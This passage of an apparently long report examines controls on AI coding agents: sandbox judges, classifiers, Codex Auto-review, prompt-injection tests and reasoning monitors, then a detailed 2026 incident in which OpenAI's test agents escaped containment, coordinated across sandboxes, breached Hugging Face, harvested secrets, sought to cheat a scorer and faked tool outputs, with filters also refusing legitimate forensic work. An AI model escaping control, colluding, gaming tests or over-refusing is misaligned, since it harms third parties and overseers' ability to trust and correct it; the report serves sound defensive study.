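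Wu and colleagues propose Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with the network switched off. It then gives a judge a short report of the effects, such as deleted files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read. Caper keeps the changes if the judge approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. Tether, the policy engine tested on recorded runs, works in much the same way but applies formal rules to the effects. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER.

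Another experiment, outside Claude Code, had the same judge make decisions on the hidden-tool tasks with three kinds of evidence, to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the information it had.

| Evidence given to the judge | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
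| The same, with effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the judge treated nearly everything as suspicious. Observing the effects removed almost all the false blocks. With the report, a weaker judge also blocked far fewer safe twins, but its harm rate rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent, so good evidence does not fully make up for a poor judge.

The median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. Caper cannot undo a message that has left the machine, so it needs the network switched off or redirected. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and delay its damage, and neither benchmark includes such a program.

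### Comparison with human approval

In practice, the alternative to a classifier is often a tired user approving permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

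Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. The command never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0 per cent). Anthropic also reports how many commands were blocked by only one of the two, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

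| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review every command alongside the classifier would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. Their attention also declined during a session. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

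The setting probably made the testers perform worse than developers would at work. They had no codebase of their own to protect and nothing to lose from a mistake. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have hurried to finish the coding. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which makes them easier for a classifier to judge. In the ambiguous cases that Ji and colleagues studied, users would often know which jobs were theirs, while the classifier would not.

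Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the study and published the result to justify a change to its product. Its post doesn't list the commands or give a false-block rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. False blocks were rare in the March tests, so it is unlikely that over-blocking explains the score. The gap between 143 and 937 is also too wide to explain easily by ordinary bias in the setting. The study is good evidence that routine clicking provides little protection, but much weaker evidence about a careful engineer reviewing changes to her own database.

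Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

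Users chose their own mode, however, and may well have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. A higher rate of serious harm in manual sessions could therefore reflect riskier work rather than worse approvals.

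A Gusto team found denials in about 10 per cent of the session transcripts it analysed. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show whether the denials were correct. At the March false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 tool calls would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false block even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

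Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

That total includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the improvements. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12 per cent, the new one would be about 8 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

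Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios in which a web page or tool result contains planted instructions. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode. The models also resisted nearly every attack with auto mode off and permission checks bypassed (the average success rate was 0.09 per cent), so the result gives little information about the classifier.

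The attackers had also optimised their text against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so text optimised for the newer models might work better. Willison (2026), a programmer who has repeatedly warned about this kind of attack on coding agents, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a second agent approves or denies the request after considering the user's intentions and the likely consequences.

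*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from internal use at OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The paper describes these figures as illustrative, since the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox settings.

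The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had also approved. People readily click "approve", so some of its denials in the other 0.9 per cent may have been correct rather than false blocks.

The safety tests used existing and invented cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of attacks that planted instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues report in a footnote that the second rate fell to 90.2 per cent when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, but they argue that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. The 9.7 per cent miss rate for overeager actions is lower than Anthropic's 17 per cent, but Anthropic's figure came from real incidents, so the comparison doesn't show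 which reviewer is better.

Trajectory Labs also tested Codex with its 72 scenarios. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. The reviewer probably made a real difference here, because the model alone was more vulnerable. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for this test, and its post notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

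The sandbox determines which actions the reviewer checks. According to OpenAI, these include network requests that the sandbox blocks and edits outside the permitted folders, while routine actions inside the sandbox run without review. An agent might therefore delete the user's source code inside the permitted folder without triggering a review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks would not reach its reviewer under the default settings.

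Judges can be misled, and OpenAI's testers got Auto-review to approve commands it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this class of system ever to provide firm guarantees. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* combines the reviewer with a sandbox and a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. That policy, like the daily cap, still applies when the judge makes a mistake.

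### What a judge does to a whole task

Company figures mostly concern single decisions. Ray also measured what happens to attacks and ordinary work when a judge can interrupt a live agent.

He first tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. He scored each judge on a common measure, how often it gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen permitted item. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The judges scored between 66 and 86 per cent, and larger models were not consistently better. With so few items, the test could usually detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more between judges.

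A model with a respectable score can still work poorly as a gate. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, scored 81 per cent, but when Ray set its threshold for a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, the model wrongly blocked 78 per cent of permitted items.

The instructions had no surrounding conversation, which makes them harder to judge. Ray therefore prepared 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and wording. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one version and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters, a measure of model size, gave the unauthorised version the higher score 97 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so 56 per cent of the time, and one with half a billion did no better than chance. All three judges received information about where the instruction came from, but only the largest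 benefited much from it.

Ray then reran a small agent on 949 attacked tasks with no gate, with a lenient gate and with a strict one.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tool calls blocked | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | None | 25.4% |
| Lenient, 7-billion-parameter judge | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict, 3-billion-parameter judge | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to four, but it did so by blocking 78 per cent of the agent's calls. Blocking the same share at random would leave about 10 attacks if each needed one call and about two if each needed two, ignoring retries. The result is therefore weak evidence that the judge can tell attacks from ordinary work. The lenient gate disrupted ordinary work much less, but its smaller reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

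In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate the numbers were 29 and 22, so 51 attacks had a different outcome but the total that succeeded fell by only seven. The agent was weak, failing about three-quarters of its tasks even without a gate. A company with a more capable agent could lose more useful work to a gate that blocks 78 per cent of calls.

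### Monitoring written reasoning

Another kind of monitor checks the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. This could help when an action is ambiguous on its own. The assistant might open forty bank statements to look for a missing invoice number or because the doctored invoice told it to, and its written reasoning might reveal which.

Anthropic treats monitoring a model's reasoning as a complement to blocking its actions. Blocking can still stop a forbidden action when the model conceals its harmful plan, and reasoning monitors may reveal such a plan when the model's actions look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues likewise recommend reasoning monitors because Auto-review cannot solve the problem of a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer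 never checks.

A reasoning monitor depends on the model writing down what drives its actions. If the model wrote less, or learned to leave out its intentions, the monitor would lose its evidence even if the actions stayed the same. The monitor must also read text that Anthropic removes from its classifier's input because it might persuade the classifier. Letting such a monitor raise alarms therefore seems safer than letting it approve actions, since a plausible excuse could do less damage. Neither company's account gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for a reasoning monitor, so the public case for one rests much more on argument than the case for judging actions does.

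## Incident reports from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident tested a sandbox, network restrictions, a monitoring tool and on-call staff against capable agents that kept looking for another way out. Most benchmarks test only one control at a time, often against prewritten attacks.

### The controls around the test

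The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI described the controls around them in a technical report of 26 August:

- Each agent ran in its own isolated container and was supposed to have no contact with the others.
- Network rules blocked direct connections to the internet. Agents installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by the company JFrog.
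- A cybersecurity monitoring tool raised alerts about suspicious activity in the research environment.
- On-call staff investigated the alerts and advised on whether to stop a run.

OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the system prompts from OpenAI's products, or Auto-review, a second agent that checks risky actions in Codex. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning, but mainly for its internal coding agents.

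The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100, and that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after it had learned what to look for. Flagging most of the actions might still not have been enough, because the agents shared their discoveries, and one missed action could have helped hundreds of them.

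### From the first notes to the discovery

The dates below come from OpenAI, except the end date of the Hugging Face intrusion, which comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze.

| Date | What the agents did | What the controls and staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving notes for each other in the package service | No recorded response |
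| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at around this time, but the route stayed open |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the service | No recorded response |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | The monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
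| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After another alert, staff found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | Tried to reach outside addresses | A rebuilt service refused three early attempts, and cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 9 July | Tried to connect directly to the internet | Network controls refused the connection, but the agent got out through the package service |
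| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure | The monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |

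### A permitted route that gave too much access

OpenAI provided the package service so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet. The agents left the notes as files on the service. Many research workloads shared a login that allowed this, so it didn't require a security flaw, but the agents needed flaws in the service to reach the internet.

The network rules blocked an agent's attempts to connect directly but allowed traffic to the package service, so containment depended on the service having no exploitable flaws. This made the service part of the security mechanism, as Anderson warned would happen with any program that escapes the check.

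The July rebuild fixed the known problems but left the agents' route to the internet in place. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new version came online.

### Alerts that did not stop the run

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine. The tool had detected a real problem and the investigators had identified the right evaluation, but the run continued.

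The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so signs of an attack are normal. However, the responders had learned that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

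A monitor's detection rate can overstate the protection it gives. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of dangerous runs, and staff stop half of those in time. Only 45 per cent of dangerous runs are stopped. A gate that immediately blocks an action avoids this loss, although it may block more legitimate work.

Letting the behaviour continue may also have made it worse. Some of the May activity took place in training runs, which reward a model for completing tasks and make it more likely to repeat behaviour that led to rewards. OpenAI found that rewards had reinforced unauthorised probing of the training environment, and that the probing increased during one of the runs that produced the main model in the breach. Some of that model's training also took place while the first message board was available.

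### Hundreds of agents sharing what they found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident from inside OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

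One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (name redacted), sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which then delegated parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

Someone who checked each run separately would have seen only part of the evidence. On 10 July, for example, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. An agent in another run could then use one without having searched for it. A monitor would have had to connect the two runs through the board to understand what was happening.

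The same problem affected OpenAI's staff. The people who handled the June alert had linked it to a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know the board existed or why it mattered when they dealt with the package service's failure in early July. Cyber evaluations then resumed, and agents built another board within about a day.

### Late detection at both companies

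OpenAI found the breach of Hugging Face while investigating a 19 July alert about activity inside its own infrastructure. OpenAI says that activity did not contribute to the attack. The next day, a week after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

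Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. In the meantime, the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents disabled the tool, but it is difficult to make a control tamper-proof, as Anderson requires, when the agents can read its credentials.

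Hugging Face's systems also produced signals during the attack. About two-thirds of the agents' recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. Two accounts of Hugging Face's technical timeline disagree about why the response was slow. According to noze, the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected them during the attack. According to *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, the system connected them but failed to alert the on-call team.

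The newsletter's version fits better with *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which Hugging Face reports that correlating signals revealed the compromise. The repairs Hugging Face lists include a change that lets a serious signal reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters refused the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The false blocks hindered the investigation, but Hugging Face does not say that they delayed containment.

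### The controls that held

Several of Hugging Face's controls worked as designed, including a network allowlist, a list of the only addresses a system may connect to. *The agent was cheating on a test*, an analysis by the security company Anzenna, reports that the allowlist in the dataset-processing system rejected outside addresses before the system could fetch anything from them. The agents abandoned that approach and got in through another part of the same system, which the allowlist did not cover.

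Intelliway's blog post *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another allowlist stopped a connection to a managed database, that Hugging Face's credential store denied 84 operations, and that no attempt to change the company's cloud resources succeeded. The agents could still read one internal database, but noze reports that they never wrote to it and that network records rule out bulk copying.

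These controls probably limited the damage greatly. The agents had gained write access to Hugging Face's source code, which might have let them tamper with software that other companies download. Hugging Face's review found that its published packages and the models and datasets its customers use were unaltered.

The failures at Hugging Face included ordinary permission mistakes. One shared account had been misconfigured with administrator rights over several clusters (groups of machines), so the agents gained those rights when they obtained its credential. As at OpenAI, legitimate access was broader than anyone had intended.

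### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and Hugging Face both say the agents were looking for answers to the test. In its timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to "steal the test solutions". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

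In a short summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat that could produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the cheat would have worked.

Their explanation is more convincing than Hugging Face's because they had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents did. However, they relied on AI agents to analyse much of this material, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. Some of the attackers did want particular solutions, and noze reports that they gained access to five datasets containing those solutions.

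The agents' motive affects which repairs would help. Better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them and wanted to fool the scorer. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers. OpenAI also reports that the agents modified a private repository and triggered an automated build, but that nobody merged the change. Intelliway reports that an execution policy blocked the malicious build script. According to the accounts, no malicious change reached the published software,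 but they differ on how far the attempt got.

**Tampering with records.** OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues found false tool outputs in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, because agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. This disagreement matters for any monitor that relies on transcripts.

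The two findings may concern different sets of records. Greenblatt adds that the false outputs were small, obvious tests and that the investigators found no case of an agent altering the original transcript afterwards. Even so, a monitor that relied on those transcripts would have received some false information.

No independent investigation has tested OpenAI's account of its own controls. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but its agreed scope excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and the planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say any important removals are noted in the text.

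### OpenAI's repairs and the incident of 20 September

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which isolate the code more strongly from the underlying computer. It also applies two independent layers of network restrictions and has begun limiting outbound connections to approved destinations.

OpenAI expanded the monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation runs for its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was also developing a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

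OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. The new rule about pausing is probably the more important fix, because it would have required the people who responded to the June alert to justify letting the run continue.

OpenAI had also paused internal use of an earlier long-horizon model, one that works on a task for a long time, and restored access with a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment* dates OpenAI's post on long-horizon models to 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. A sequence monitor could recognise a plan whose individual steps look harmless. It would still need to combine sequences from different agents to trace a credential found in one run and used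 in another.

On 20 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its repairs, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

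The network restrictions had failed again, but OpenAI's response was much stronger than in June. The incident is an imperfect test of the repairs because OpenAI had said in August that some were unfinished.

### What incident reports can establish

One well-documented breach is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The July breach showed that agents in separate sandboxes can organise a joint attack. Detailed reports can also identify causes, such as the shared login and the decision of 27 June, but it is harder to work out how much each cause mattered. Stopping the June run might have prevented the breach, or agents in a later run might have found the same route.

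The reports do not show how often the controls succeed. OpenAI's account would read much the same whether this was the only breach in 10,000 evaluations or one of ten. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and only about 1,200 of them used the main message board. This does not show that the controls contained all the others, because many may never have tried to get out.

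Reports also cover only the incidents that someone notices, and the records behind them may be incomplete. OpenAI learned only afterwards that agents had first written a file to the package service on 20 April. At Hugging Face, according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. An early statement that there was "no evidence" of further access would therefore have been a weak reason to believe that none had occurred.

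METR has called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether a developer's repairs address the root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. To estimate how often safeguards work, investigators would also need figures from ordinary operation, including how many agents tried to leave their sandboxes, how many of those attempts raised an alert, and how many runs staff stopped before harm occurred.

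## Agent registries: what a lookup proves

A week after the July intrusion at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Registry designers want a lookup to show within milliseconds who is responsible for an agent. But a registry can help only with agents that identify themselves, and intruders have good reason not to. It is more useful in ordinary business, when an agent has to decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar one.

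### One lookup, step by step

Suppose the user wonders whether the roofer's invoice is fair, and an unknown agent called QuoteCheck offers to check it for $20. QuoteCheck needs a copy of the invoice, which contains the user's home address. The assistant's harness looks up QuoteCheck before the assistant replies.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, describe a design that suits this example. Most of them work at the China Internet Network Information Center. In their design, many separate registries hold the entries, and a search service called a resolver keeps copies of them. The lookup could run as follows:

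1. The harness sends QuoteCheck's name to the resolver. The entry comes back with QuoteCheck's network address, details of its certificate, an expiry date and the abilities its owner claims for it.
2. The harness sends QuoteCheck a random number. QuoteCheck signs the number, and the harness checks the signature. A new number each time stops an impostor from replaying an old signature.
3. The harness checks the certificate that links QuoteCheck's key to its name.
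4. The harness checks whether anyone has revoked the certificate or the entry.
5. The assistant decides whether to go ahead, subject to its own policies.

A signature depends on a pair of keys, which are numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. RSA, one of the older signature schemes, is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, QuoteCheck raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The harness raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the number QuoteCheck signed. If someone changes the 4 to a 5 on the way, the check fails. Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to factor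 those.

The signature shows that QuoteCheck holds a particular private key. The harness must also check that the key belongs to that name, and it does this with a certificate, which is a statement linking a name to a public key, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root authority whose key the harness already has. The harness checks each signature in this chain and rejects QuoteCheck if any fails. Web browsers do the same when they connect to a secure site.

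Before admitting QuoteCheck, the registry makes the applicant prove control of its internet domain, for example by publishing a code there. The registry then adds its own suffix to the domain, so the name also identifies the registry that checked it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent from `abc.com` becomes `abc.com.atiagent.cn`.

A stolen key can keep passing checks until its revocation reaches the resolver. Suppose a thief copies QuoteCheck's private key at noon. The owner notices at three o'clock, the registry revokes the certificate at once, and the resolver next updates its copies at four. The thief passes every check for four hours. The harness could block the thief during the last hour by querying the registry directly, but no lookup can reveal a theft that the owner hasn't noticed.

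Zhang and colleagues offer two stronger levels of checking. The first consults a public log of registrations, which makes it hard to replace a certificate without leaving a trace. The second also compares the certificate's key with signed records in the domain name system. Both provide better evidence that the key and the name belong together, but neither shows whether QuoteCheck can judge a roofing invoice or will keep the address private. The recipient rule therefore still requires the user to approve QuoteCheck before the invoice goes out.

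### Who admits an agent and who can remove it

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance. Several of the researchers helped design one of the five, the NANDA Index, so the comparison is not independent. The table below covers three of these five designs and three others.

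| Design | Who admits an agent | What they check | How an entry ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Nobody, since the owner publishes the card | The website's own certificate | The owner takes the card down |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority | The link between name and key | The entry lapses without renewal, or the authority revokes the certificate |
| NANDA Index | The index, with separate issuers signing claims about the agent | The signatures on those claims | An issuer withdraws its claim |
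| ERC-8004 | Nobody, since anyone can register for a network fee | Control of a blockchain wallet | The owner can change it, but no central authority can remove it |
| Company directory, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company's administrators | The agent's place in the company and its permissions | An administrator disables it |
| Federated design by Zhang and colleagues | A registry that the root has approved | Control of a domain or other identifier | The registry removes the agent, or the root removes the whole registry |

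A2A (Agent2Agent) is Google's protocol for communication between agents. Its agent card is a file, kept at a fixed address on the owner's website, that lists what the agent can do and how to sign in to it. The Agent Name Service is modeled on the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. NANDA keeps a small central index that points to AgentFacts, which are signed records stored elsewhere. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared public ledgers.

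The MCP Registry, which lists tool servers, falls between the open and controlled designs. According to Singh and colleagues, a publisher must sign in with an account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and must prove control of a domain to use its name. The registry stores only descriptions and leaves the security of the code to the services that host it.

If an entry is wrong, whoever relied on it normally bears the loss. The user would lose her $20 and her privacy whether QuoteCheck came from an agent card, the Agent Name Service, NANDA, ERC-8004 or a federated registry. A signed claim in NANDA at least identifies an issuer to complain to. ERC-8004 allows for validators who stake money they could lose for a false report. With a company directory, the company usually bears the loss because it also owns the agent.

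A company directory can therefore be strict, and its administrators can act quickly. Disabling an entry typically stops new sign-ins, but an access token the agent already holds may work until it expires. The same gap weakens the assistant's revocation rule. The directory also helps mainly with the company's own agents, but QuoteCheck belongs to someone else.

A root authority protects users from a corrupt registry, but its mistakes can harm many honest agents. If it removes a registry with 10,000 honest agents because of ten bad ones, all 10,000 lose their standing until they register elsewhere. The results Zhang and colleagues report are about speed. Their prototype took an average of 58 milliseconds to register an agent and 25 to find one, and handled more than 29,000 searches a second. These figures don't measure how often a registry would admit an impostor or remove an honest agent.

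### Five claims about an unknown agent

People can read an entry as support for claims that go far beyond what anyone checked.

| Claim | Designs that support it |
|---|---|
| This key controls this name | All of them |
| This organisation is responsible | Company directories, and other designs if someone has checked the organisation |
| This software is running | Designs that use attested hardware, such as TessIndex and, on paper, ERC-8004 |
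| This agent can do the task | TessIndex, for the task it tested |
| This agent will behave well | None, although ratings may give some evidence |

A lookup can correctly confirm that a key controls a name and still mislead the user. A fraudster can register `quote-check.example`, pass every test of control and receive a valid certificate for it. The harness would confirm the name, but the user might not notice the hyphen that distinguishes it from the genuine one.

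It is harder to establish who is responsible for an agent, because a domain's owner may be anonymous. Under the federated design, a registry can review an organisation's identity when an agent has no domain, but an agent with a domain may need only to prove control of it. An ERC-8004 entry belongs to a wallet, which identifies only a key. The entry is a token that can be sold, so the agent's owner can change while its ID number and ratings stay the same.

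To show which software is running, a registry needs evidence from the computer that runs it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a fingerprint of the program loaded into it. The harness can compare this with the fingerprint of a version that someone has inspected. But if the program calls a language model hosted by another company, that model can change without changing the fingerprint.

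AGNTCY, another design that Singh and colleagues compare, stores each entry under a fingerprint of its contents, so any change to the entry produces a new address. This protects the published description, but the agent that answers a request may not match it.

A lookup in most registries doesn't prove that an agent can do a task, because the agent's owner writes the description of its abilities. NANDA lets an issuer sign such a claim, which is useful if the issuer tested the agent and much less useful if it copied the owner's description. In *TessIndex*, a preprint posted in August, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) propose testing an agent's abilities before it enters the registry. They are affiliated with Tesseris, the platform that TessIndex belongs to.

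The agent's creator states the expected result and chooses conditions from a library. The agent then performs a dummy task in a trusted execution environment. A group of verifiers checks the record of the run against the conditions, and if they agree, they post a proof on a blockchain. For example, QuoteCheck might receive an invoice with a $90 overcharge and pass if it finds the overcharge.

This is better evidence than a description, but a single pass is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. QuoteCheck would need to pass 59 independent tests in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence. The creator also chooses the test conditions and might choose easy ones. Some claims can't be tested with a dummy task. Goenka and colleagues give a target return as an example of a claimed result, but a practice trade can show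 only that an agent can place an order, not that it will achieve that return.

TessIndex is a design, and it leaves benchmarks and tests against attackers for future work. The attacks to be studied include fake ability claims, corrupt verifiers and the reuse of expired proofs. The design also holds the buyer's money in escrow until verifiers agree that the agent did the work, which would protect the user's $20 but not her address.

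No test at registration can establish that an agent will behave well. QuoteCheck might find every overcharge and still sell the addresses it collects. It could also be honest but be misled by a doctored invoice an hour after passing all its checks. At best, a registry can offer a record of past conduct, whose value depends on who wrote it.

### Who is in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is easy to study because its entries are public. It has an identity registry for names, a reputation registry for ratings and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. The first two have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026.

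For their June 2026 preprint *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
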